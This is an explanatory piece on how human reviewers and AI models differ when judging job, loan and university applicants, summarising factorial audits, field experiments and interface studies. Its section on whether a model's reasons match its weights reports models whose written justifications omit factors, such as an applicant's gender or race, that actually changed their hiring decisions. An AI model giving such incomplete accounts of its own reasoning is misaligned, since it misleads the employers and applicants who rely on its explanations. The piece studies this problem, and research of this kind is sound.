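A factorial design removes the problem by making every combination of attributes equally common. Two kinds of university and two kinds of letter make four applications, and half the applicants from each kind of university have a strong letter. The two kinds of university then get the same average rating, which correctly shows that the university has no weight.

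Ten attributes with three values each can be combined into 59,049 different applications. A language model can score all of them but a recruiter cannot, so studies of people use a selection. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), for example, 1,725 people from the UK and the US with hiring experience chose between paired candidates who differed only in the attributes the researchers varied.

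Factorial designs include some combinations of attributes that would hardly ever occur in real life. They also measure only the attributes that researchers thought to vary, so they would not have revealed that bail judges respond to grooming.

### Splitting one disagreement into factors

Anyone who knows both sets of weights can work out which factors account for a disagreement about a particular applicant. In this invented example, a recruiter and a model both give the average applicant 60 points out of 100 and require at least 50 for an interview. The second column shows how this applicant differs from the average one.

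| Factor | Applicant's difference | Recruiter's weight | Model's weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | −3 | 2 | 6 | (6 − 2) × −3 = −12 |
| Points on a skills test | +10 | 1.5 | 1 | (1 − 1.5) × 10 = −5 |
| Months out of work | +12 | −1 | −0.5 | (−0.5 + 1) × 12 = +6 |

The recruiter's score is 60 − 6 + 15 − 12 = 57, and the model's is 60 − 18 + 10 − 6 = 46, a gap of −11. Experience contributes −12, more than the whole gap, and the model's smaller penalty for unemployment partly offsets it. To settle this case, the recruiter and her manager should discuss how much three missing years of experience matter.

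A large difference in weights has no effect on an applicant who is average on that factor. The same recruiter and model would agree about the experience of someone with the usual number of years, even though one gives experience three times the weight the other does. The split therefore depends on the comparison applicant, and it is meaningful only if both sides use the scale in the same way.

Real ratings also include a remainder. If the recruiter had given this applicant 63 points, the three factors would leave 6 unexplained. She might have heard something encouraging on the phone, or her scores might vary from day to day.

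The split also assumes that the effects of different factors add up. An applicant who lacks two required qualifications may lose more than the sum of the two penalties. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests a language model for such interactions by changing one or more required qualifications. The test uses 210 résumé versions and 14 job descriptions.

### The weights of one language model

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a factorial study at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where the researchers work. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers in France and 16 project briefs, and paired every profile with every brief. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Malt used, scored each of the 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10 for the probability of hiring and gave a short justification. The researchers ran every pair three times, and the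 score changed for only 2.5% of pairs.

A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance in the scores. A more flexible statistical model that allowed for interactions explained only 93%, so the scores came close to a simple points system. The table shows how changing one attribute affected an otherwise well-matched candidate.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience (one year when the brief asked for five) | −2.25 |
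| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | Almost 0 |

This ranking depends on the values the researchers chose for the profiles. Experience might have ranked lower if the minimum had been four years instead of one.

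The average effect of a name was close to zero, but the weights on other attributes changed with the name. When everything else matched the brief, a man with an Arabic-sounding name scored 0.026 points less than one with a European name. Too little experience lowered his score by 0.071 points less than it lowered the other man's, but having no reputation lowered it by 0.068 points more. He would therefore score 0.045 points higher than the other man if both had too little experience, and 0.094 points lower if both had no reputation. For women, inexperience lowered the score less, but charging too little lowered it more.

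Hoffmann and colleagues describe these as fundamentally different criteria for different groups, which seems too strong for effects this small. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a shift of less than a tenth of a point would matter only when candidates were almost tied. But near-ties are common when a client chooses from a long list. When the model ranked three profiles at a time instead of scoring them separately, names and education carried more weight. In a second set of profiles, for web content writers, female names lowered the average score. An employer therefore cannot assume that weights measured for one job or one kind of prompt apply to another.

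The study did not measure any recruiter's weights. Hoffmann and colleagues propose asking recruiters to rate the same fictional profiles, then using those ratings to choose real candidates to recommend to them, which would give the recruiters a reason to answer honestly. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether a recruiter would penalise inexperience more or less than the model did. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an older model, and its successors may weigh these attributes differently.

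### Recruiters in Ecuador and their AI counterparts

In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) gave recruiters and a language model the same choices between job applicants. They hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador for what looked like a consulting job. Each recruiter compared two applicants for each of ten vacancies and referred one. The two had similar education, experience and age, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants.

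The researchers then created teams of 277 AI recruiters with GPT-4o mini, also an older model. "Robots" received only the task. "Avatars" were also told to imitate the background and personality of a particular human recruiter. "Clones" had the same instructions as avatars but were limited to the parts of the website that matched their human counterpart's session. A last team chose at random.

To compare everyone on one scale, Abril and colleagues adapted a method from exam marking. The "correct answer" to each choice was the one a typical AI would make, and each recruiter's score, *m*, measured how machine-like their choices were:

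probability of making the AI's choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*m* − *b*)))

The number *b* is the score at which a recruiter has a 50% chance of agreeing with the AI about that pair, and *a* measures how sharply the pair separates machine-like recruiters from the others.

| Team | Average score, in human standard deviations from the human average |
|---|---|
| Robots | +1.77 |
| Avatars | +1.53 |
| Clones | +0.80 |
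| Human recruiters | 0 |
| Random choice | −0.30 |

Having the AI imitate a recruiter's personality closed little of the gap, while limiting what it could see closed much more. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from what the recruiters read, since a busy person may open only part of a file that a model reads in full. An employer who measured recruiters' weights without checking what they had read could conclude that they don't care about an attribute they never saw.

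The mixture of teams that best matched the human scores was 89% random choice and 11% Robots. Abril and colleagues suggest that this randomness may be a kind of fairness, since the applicants in each pair were about equally qualified. But the scale measures only agreement with the AI. A recruiter who consistently followed her own rule, even an unfair one, would look random if her rule had nothing to do with the AI's. A better test would be whether recruiters agreed with one another, which the researchers could check because 17 to 40 recruiters saw each pair.

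Recruiters had to be more machine-like to agree with the AI about jobs that required a degree than about jobs such as warehouse assistant. Even for the degree-level jobs, about three-quarters of recruiters were more likely than not to make the same choice as the AI. The applicants were fictional, so the study cannot show whether the recruiters or the AI chose better.

### Job interviews and what happened a year later

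Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and collected recorded answers to five interview questions from 1,019 real applicants. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and scored the applicants, without knowing that an AI was also scoring them. The AI, a commercial tool that most of the largest American companies use, read only the transcripts and used the same criteria as the recruiters, such as communication and composure.

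The AI's scores and the recruiters' scores correlated at 0.43. Noise among the recruiters explains only part of the disagreement. When all four recruiters scored the same 100 interviews, their scores correlated at 0.66 with one another. If each recruiter's score was a shared judgement plus independent noise, and the AI matched the shared judgement perfectly, its correlation with a single recruiter would have been √0.66, or about 0.81.

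The clearest differences involved gender and ethnicity. Men made up 59% of the applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 32% of the pool, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. The paper also reports a wider gender gap in the top tenth, but the recruiters gave so many tied scores that their "top tenth" contained the same applicants as their top quarter.

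The AI's shortlist differed more from the pool than the recruiters' did, but these figures don't show which was fairer or what weights produced the difference. The recruiters may have responded to candidates' voices and faces, which the AI did not receive, or they may have judged the same words differently. Giving some recruiters only the transcripts would help separate these explanations.

About a year later, the researchers found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome changed with a score one standard deviation higher. The last two columns come from a calculation that includes both scores at once.

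| Outcome | AI score alone | Recruiter score alone | AI score, with both included | Recruiter score, with both included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Unemployed applicant found work | +7.9 | +1.2 | +8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | +7.7 | −4.0 |

The AI's scores matched later outcomes better than the recruiters' scores in every row, but the difference was clearly significant only for seniority, which the researchers had not planned to study. Neither set of scores predicted much. The AI's explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' explained less than 1%.

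Finding another job is also an imperfect measure of a candidate's quality. It depends on other employers' decisions, and some of those employers may have used the same AI or a similar one. Applicants whose answers suit such tools would then get more offers, whether or not they were good at the job. Performance ratings after hiring would be better evidence.

If the AI did judge better, consistency may be part of the reason. It was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. Like the "predicted judge" in the bail studies, it follows people's general habits without the random variation in one person's judgments. Avery and colleagues found that the recruiters' scores drifted over the day, and that scores given later were worse at predicting which applicants got new jobs.

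They also argue that recruiters anchored on the first answer, since the recruiters' scores for it correlated at over 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. But the recruiters' scores for the later answers correlated just as strongly with one another. A general impression of the candidate would produce the same pattern, even if the first answer had no special influence. Asking the questions in a random order would show which explanation is right.

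### Where the 90% figure comes from

The recruiters in that study never saw the AI's scores. When people do see a recommendation, their choices may stop being independent evidence. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied 528 people in the United States from an online research panel. Norton (2026) described the result more broadly than the study found, reporting for TechRepublic that recruiters follow biased AI recommendations 90% of the time.

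Each participant saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two White candidates and two candidates of another race were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. In the most biased version, the simulated AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two of one race and one of the other. The 90% figure is the estimated chance that the two were of the race the AI favoured, when the job was high-status and the AI was the most biased one. Without recommendations, the chance was about even. The AI's recommendations therefore raised a qualified candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% if they were of the favoured race, and lowered it to about 55% if they were of the other.

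This is a large effect, but the study did not test whether people would follow the AI when the evidence contradicted its recommendation. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to choose among them. A harder test would have the AI recommend against the best candidate.

Even so, the results are worrying for employers who rely on a person to correct a biased model. With the less extreme biases, which the researchers based on real models, participants' choices closely matched the AI's. People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a considerable extent. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) adds that recognising the bias did not seem enough to cancel it.

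Hiring experience made no detectable difference, so professional recruiters might behave similarly, but this result was exploratory and few participants screened applicants for a living. The paper also reports that taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing raised the selection of candidates who went against stereotypes by 13%. Norton recommends taking this result seriously, although none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

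### Whether a model's reasons match its weights

Asking a language model to explain its decision seems much easier than scoring thousands of fictional profiles, but the explanation can be wrong in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

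*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, found that the models' reasons broadly matched the weights behind their choices, but with some large gaps. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total weight but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand accounted for only 2% of the weight but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested the match case by case. Four models, each run with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products described by four attributes, such as safety and durability. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers estimated each model's weights from 400 choice problems and used them to predict its choices on another 100.

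The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices. The model named the attribute with the largest estimated influence in only 61.0% of cases, ranging from 37% to 85% depending on the model and the subject. Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes were nearly tied. When one attribute clearly dominated, the model named a different one only 11% of the time.

Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the stated and estimated reasons differed. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated weight changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The stated reasons were therefore relevant but less reliable than the weights. None of these tasks involved hiring, and the models were fairly small.

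The best evidence on hiring comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had one AI suggest factors that might influence a decision and write two versions of each application that differed in only one of those factors. Seven other models then decided whether to interview each candidate and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers looked for factors that changed decisions but that the models cited as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

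Five of the seven models favoured women, though their responses usually didn't mention this, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were about three to five percentage points, so among 100 pairs of otherwise identical applications, the favoured version would get three to five more interviews. All the applications were for software engineering. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports gaps in interview rates of up to 12% when the prompt included realistic company details and told the model to be selective. The written reasoning did not reveal these gaps.

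Some models mention such factors more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as irrelevant, so a model that wrote that race did not matter and then decided partly by race would still count as having mentioned it.

Some evidence suggests that models can report their weights. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training models to make choices with particular weights, using 5,000 choices to estimate the weights they had learned, and then asking the models to state those weights. The study concludes that language models can describe the processes behind their decisions. This is encouraging, but a model that can report its weights on request may still give incomplete reasons for an ordinary hiring decision.

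### Comparing a recruiter's reasons with a model's

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites weak technical skills, while a model accepts the same applicant and cites strong ones. Their disagreement may come from something other than skills. The employer can test what affected the model's decision by weakening the skills in the application and running the model again, then changing the name, the career gap and any other details that might matter, one at a time. If the verdict changes with the career gap but not with the skills, discussing the applicant's skills will not explain why the model accepted.

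The recruiter's reasons need checking too. In a 1971 review of research on judgement, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people tend to overestimate how much weight they give to minor cues. A recruiter would remember an application she had just read, so the employer would have to mix altered versions in with other applications or estimate her weights from many past ratings. The recruiter and the model should assess the same altered applications, the recruiter before she sees the model's recommendation.

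Matching reasons from a recruiter and a model can be just as misleading. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters generally felt that they made the decisions, but AI tools had often helped define the job's requirements, write the interview criteria or summarise what candidates said. If a recruiter and a model both cite "ownership of projects", they may both have taken the phrase from criteria an AI wrote, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

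Stated reasons are still useful for generating hypotheses. Gemini's justifications in the Malt study suggested that it marked down freelancers with low rates because a low rate "may indicate limited experience". The study's data could be used to test this explanation, because the profiles stated each person's years of experience. If the explanation is right, a low rate should count less against a developer with nine years' experience than against one with a single year.

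## Loan and university applications where models are inconsistent

A hiring model's stated reasons may not match the factors that changed its decision. The factors behind a loan model's recommendation can be inconsistent with each other, which sometimes helps loan officers catch a mistake. Separate models can also disagree. At one American university, two models of similar accuracy gave most applicants different scores, so the same reviewer could look strict compared with one model and lenient compared with the other.

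### A field experiment on overruling a loan algorithm

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

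In all four, the final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, counting both correct approvals and correct rejections. Showing the rationale reduced this benefit when information was limited and increased it when information was rich.

Wang and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean an evaluator overriding the algorithm, so without any disagreement the final decisions would have been the algorithm's. But more overrides did not always bring more benefit. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate, that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. An evaluator who overrides the algorithm very often, like an emergency doctor who sees too many exceptions, may correct more of its mistakes but add even more of her own.

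The researchers also found that differences between the evaluators' decision-making and the algorithm's led to more overrides but not to better decisions. So if a loan officer gives more weight to home ownership than the algorithm does, that may explain why they disagree, but it isn't a reason to side with the officer. "Algorithm self-contradiction" did help evaluators override at the right time.

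### What self-contradiction looks like in a loan file

Lu describes self-contradiction as a case where the factors highlighted in the algorithm's rationale appear inconsistent with each other. This could be a useful warning, as an invented example shows. A lender's model starts every applicant at a 12% risk of default and adds or subtracts percentage points for each factor. The lender rejects anyone above 15%.

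| Factor | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 12 | 12 |
| Income | +1 (slightly low) | −8 (very high) |
| Housing | +1 (rents) | −3 (owns a home) |
| Payments to other lenders | +2 (one late) | +15 (several missed) |
| Estimated risk | 16% | 16% |

The model rejects both applicants with the same score. All of A's factors count towards rejection. B's factors add up to 11 points towards approval and 15 towards rejection. One simple measure of contradiction would be the smaller total divided by the larger, which is 0 for A and 0.73 for B.

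B's score is much less reliable than A's. If each adjustment could be wrong by up to a fifth in either direction, A's risk would be between 15.2% and 16.8%, and the lender would reject A regardless. B's risk would be between 10.8% and 21.2%. The model's training data probably also includes few people like B, since homeowners with very high incomes don't often miss several payments, so it contains little evidence of how those facts combine.

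The loan officer can use the contradiction to work out what to check, but not to decide the application. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, B's estimated risk falls to 1% and the officer should approve the loan. If the income is false, the estimated risk rises to 24% and the algorithm was right to reject B, though it underestimated the risk.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, similarly suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine cases whose features form no consistent pattern. Applicant A is only borderline. An officer who approves A because she is more forgiving about renting is weighing the same facts differently, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues gives little reason to expect that to help.

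Lu says that showing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators overrode the algorithm but made their overrides more selective and effective. This claim fits the rich-information condition better than the limited one, where showing the rationale reduced the benefit. Perhaps evaluators with only a few facts could see that something was odd but had nothing to check it against. Lu adds that the overrides mainly prevented wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

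The related paper describes a field experiment with a microlender in China that gives some idea of how large such benefits can be. Loan officers saw either 12 pieces of information about each applicant or those 12 plus another 60, such as shopping habits and phone use. Arizona State University's *Better together* (2025) reports that, with the larger set, borrowers defaulted on 10.6% of loans when people decided alone, 5.2% when the AI decided alone and 3.1% when people decided with the AI and an explanation of its reasons.

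In that experiment, people achieved a lower default rate than the AI only when they had both the larger set of information and the explanations, while Wang and colleagues found a benefit in all four of their conditions. Differences in how the two papers measured success may explain part of this gap. A lender can lower its default rate by turning down more people, including good borrowers, so the default rate alone doesn't measure how many good borrowers were approved.

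### What loan officers find out by asking

An officer with applicant B's file could ask about the missed payments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners and whose loan officers do this. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let an AI make every lending decision. It then brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging enough to cover the riskiest loans.

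The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer usually spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The officers' loans averaged about 162,000 yuan, compared with 127,000 yuan under the AI's recommendations. They also had lower interest rates and longer terms. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

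The estimated average gain is weak evidence that the officers were better than the AI. Nobody knows what would have happened under the AI's terms, so the researchers scaled each loan to the size the AI had recommended and assumed the borrower would have been as likely to default. Where the AI had recommended rejection, they assumed the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. The company almost always recovered the principal, so larger loans nearly always looked better, and avoiding risky borrowers did little to improve the AI's estimated results.

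The study is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse. It identified soft information (facts that are hard to put into a database) from the officers' notes, and conflicts of interest from company records. The table converts the results into yuan of profit per 10,000 yuan lent. On average, officers added about 21 yuan.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution |
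|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −100 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −70 |
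| Employee who took the application is in a remote area | 12.6% | −60 |

The explanations of unusual cash flow are close to what applicant B's file needs. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of work on the family home, and that the work was now finished. A model given only the rising debt could not take into account that the cause had gone.

Loans handled by officers from the borrower's home town had among the worst results, even though these officers may have more private information than anyone else. Chen and colleagues suggest that they were too lenient. Officers who had fallen behind also had a reason to approve too much, and the company added to the pressure by showing everyone's progress on a large screen.

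However, soft information may not cause all of the profit linked to it. Officers have to justify their decisions in writing, so an officer who wanted to lend far more than the AI recommended may have written more about the borrower's helpful son. Because the profit estimate favours larger loans, such notes would be associated with a larger contribution even if the son made no difference.

The researchers also argue that officers added less value when they distrusted the AI. Officers' contribution was 147 yuan lower per 10,000 lent when the borrower had loans from other lenders, which the researchers treat as a sign of distrust because the AI should be better at complicated cases. But officers could also do badly in these cases just because the cases are complicated. Requesting documents that the AI had already processed seems a more direct sign of distrust, and officers' contribution was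 48 yuan lower when they did this.

In July 2024 the company began judging officers on their loans' default rate as well as the number of approvals, weighted equally. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins and remote areas did less harm. But the measures of distrust and mental fatigue were associated with larger losses than before. Officers who were more worried about bad loans may have relied more on their own judgement, both where it was useful and where it was not.

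A person may be able to improve on a lending algorithm even without new facts. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used data from LendingClub, an American lending platform that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those selected ended up with higher interest rates, and the human adjustments helped predict defaults even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that people processed the same information differently and better. This would be an exception to the finding that differences in decision-making don't help, but verification can also turn up facts missing from the borrower's profile.

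### Two admissions models for the same applicants

All these comparisons treat the algorithm's recommendation as fixed and look at how people depart from it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the recommendation itself changes in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They worked with a highly selective American university that had made test scores optional during the COVID-19 pandemic and wanted another signal to help admissions officers decide which applications to look at first.

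The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and information, including grades, essays and activities but not recommendation letters. They trained Model 1 on applicants from the 2020–21 admissions year and Model 2 on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that showed which decile (tenth) of the predictions an applicant fell into.

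Among early applicants from the following year, Model 1 gave a randomly chosen admitted applicant a higher prediction than a randomly chosen rejected one 80.9% of the time, and Model 2 82.0%. These percentages measure how well the models predicted the university's decisions, not how well the students would have done there.

Although the models were about equally accurate, they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The scores had a correlation of 0.75 and differed by an average of 1.49 deciles.

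| Difference between the two scores | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 1 decile | 33% |
| 2 deciles | 20% |
| 3 deciles | 11% |
| 4 or more deciles | 9% |

Some of the one-decile differences are trivial, because a tiny change in a prediction can move an applicant across a boundary. But one applicant in five had scores at least three deciles apart. The models' scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range and least for those at the top and bottom.

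### Whether the displayed score changed decisions

For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. The officers didn't know which model it came from. This let the researchers study the effect of a higher or lower score without inventing scores or using a model they knew was worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so it could easily be due to chance. It also did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. Among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, the estimated effect of showing the higher score was slightly negative.

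Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, so the choice of model did not decide many cases. But a one-point effect is still possible, and because only 4% of applicants get in, it would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The researchers' two possible explanations are that officers gave the score little weight, or that they took it seriously but ignored modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these, partly because every applicant had a score displayed. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were trained to predict the university's decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if officers had never looked at the scores.

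The setting probably made the officers harder to sway than the people in the hiring experiment, who had four minutes to choose among equally qualified candidates and mostly followed a biased AI. Admissions officers are experienced, they read the full application, and the university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues warn against treating their result as proof that human oversight works, since officers could ignore arbitrary differences between scores without correcting a bias that both models share.

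### How equally accurate models can disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still be right about different applicants. If each makes the right yes-or-no prediction for 80% of applicants, they could disagree about as many as 40%.

Such differences arise easily when facts about applicants tend to occur together. Suppose that 90% of applicants are either strong in both grades and class rank or weak in both, and that one model learns to rely on grades and the other on rank. The models agree about that 90%. If the university admits the two mixed groups at the same rate, the models are also equally accurate, so the past data give no reason to prefer either. But if a student has excellent grades and a low rank, perhaps because her school is very competitive, one model will place her near the top and the other near the bottom.

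The admissions models also differed because they were trained on data from different years. Model 2 scored applicants from underrepresented minorities, and those whose parents had not gone to university, about half a decile higher on average than Model 1 did. Lee and colleagues think the university's decisions about these groups had probably changed from one year to the next, so some of the disagreement probably reflects a change in what the university was looking for.

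Suppose a reviewer would put an applicant in the sixth decile, while Model 1 places the applicant in the eighth and Model 2 in the fourth. The reviewer will seem too strict if the university uses Model 1 and too lenient if it uses Model 2. Her opinion is the same in both cases, so neither disagreement is good evidence about her standards.

In the admissions data, the differences between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 2.03 deciles. If each model's score is a shared judgement plus its own independent quirks, and the quirks are equally large for both models, each model's quirks have a standard deviation of 2.03/√2, or about 1.4 deciles. A difference of about a decile between a reviewer and one model may therefore reflect only that model's quirks.

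Large gaps between a model's rating and a reviewer's also need careful interpretation. An auditor who looks for applicants whom Model 1 rated far above the reviewer will find many whom Model 1 happened to overrate. If the two models' ratings have a correlation of 0.75, an applicant whom Model 1 puts three deciles above average would, as a rough guide, be only about 2.25 deciles above average for Model 2. Part of the gap would therefore disappear under Model 2, but that change would not be evidence about the reviewer.

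### Checking a gap before explaining it

An organisation should therefore check whether a gap persists with a second model or a rerun before attributing it to the reviewer. With a language model, it can run the same case again and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options. Changing that order changed many verdicts in the depression study. A model like the university's always gives the same file the same score, so the organisation would need to retrain it on another year's cases or a random sample of past ones before rerunning the file. Different kinds of model are also worth trying, since AI models reading chest X-rays disagreed with one another about as often as radiologists did.

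These invented applicants show how the results might look:

| Applicant | Reviewer's decile | Model 1 | Model 2 | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 9 | 5 | The difference between the models |
| D | 3 | 8 | 8 | The reviewer's reasons |

If the university had used only Model 1, it would have asked the reviewer to explain both decisions. The second model's result suggests that C's case provides little evidence about the reviewer's judgment. The case may still deserve another look, because the university now knows that C's high score depended on the choice of model.

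D's case is worth discussing with the reviewer, but the models' agreement doesn't prove the reviewer wrong. Neither of the real admissions models had the recommendation letters, so if D's teacher had written about cheating, both would have missed it. Both models had also learned from many of the same past decisions and could have picked up the same prejudice. A second reviewer who reads D's full application without seeing any scores could show whether the low rating comes from something in the file or from the first reviewer's own judgement.

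The same check would help with the loan applicants. Retraining the lender's model might shift its adjustments by a fifth, which could turn B's rejection into an approval but would not change A's. A lender that hides the model's rationale from its officers could still use a second model to find files like B's and send them to an officer with time to phone the applicant.

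## Interfaces that show where reviewer and model differ

Once a university or lender finds a gap worth checking, it has to show the gap to a reviewer, and the screen's design can affect how she responds. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly in small studies. Few of those studies could measure whether the designs improved final decisions.

### Recording a verdict first

The simplest design hides the model's output until the reviewer has recorded her own verdict. This gives the organisation a verdict that the model could not have influenced. It also creates a record of every disagreement, and that record can carry legal risk.

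*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this design with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI gave a confidence level for each finding, with a red triangle if the level was 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the output and could then change their answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

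| | AI shown at once | Own verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding that only they had reported | 11% | 6% |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

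The rows for when the AI was right or wrong cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was almost the same as the other group's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they had reported something the AI had not flagged. For such findings that needed immediate care, the rate was 9%, compared with 22% in the other group.

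With 19 participants, many of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest evidence concerns the red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings to which the AI gave just under 60% confidence and 48% of those just over 60%. For radiologists who had answered first, the shares were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same for both groups of findings, so the triangle itself seems to have swayed the radiologists, especially those who saw it before forming an opinion.

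The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's, which was probably too few. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they still disagreed with it on 11%. Those figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disputes, although the reference answers were only majority opinions on X-rays chosen to be difficult.

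Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dismiss late advice because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort. They propose showing the AI's advice at once, but asking for written reasons or a second radiologist when someone disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding. The organisation would then lose the independent first verdicts. As a compromise, it could ask reviewers for a verdict before showing the AI's advice on a random sample of cases, which is enough to measure how reviewers and the model differ. This would add little time, since both groups in the study averaged just over three minutes per X-ray.

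### Missed evidence and evidence read differently

Some of the radiologists complained of searching an X-ray for something the AI had flagged and deciding that it wasn't there. Whether more explanation would have changed their minds depends on why they disagreed. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, separate two reasons. In an attention difference, the AI has detected something that the person overlooked, such as a qualification on the second page of a CV. In a comprehension difference, the person and the AI interpret the same evidence differently. For example, a hiring manager and a model might both pick up a gap in employment that only the manager considers a warning sign.

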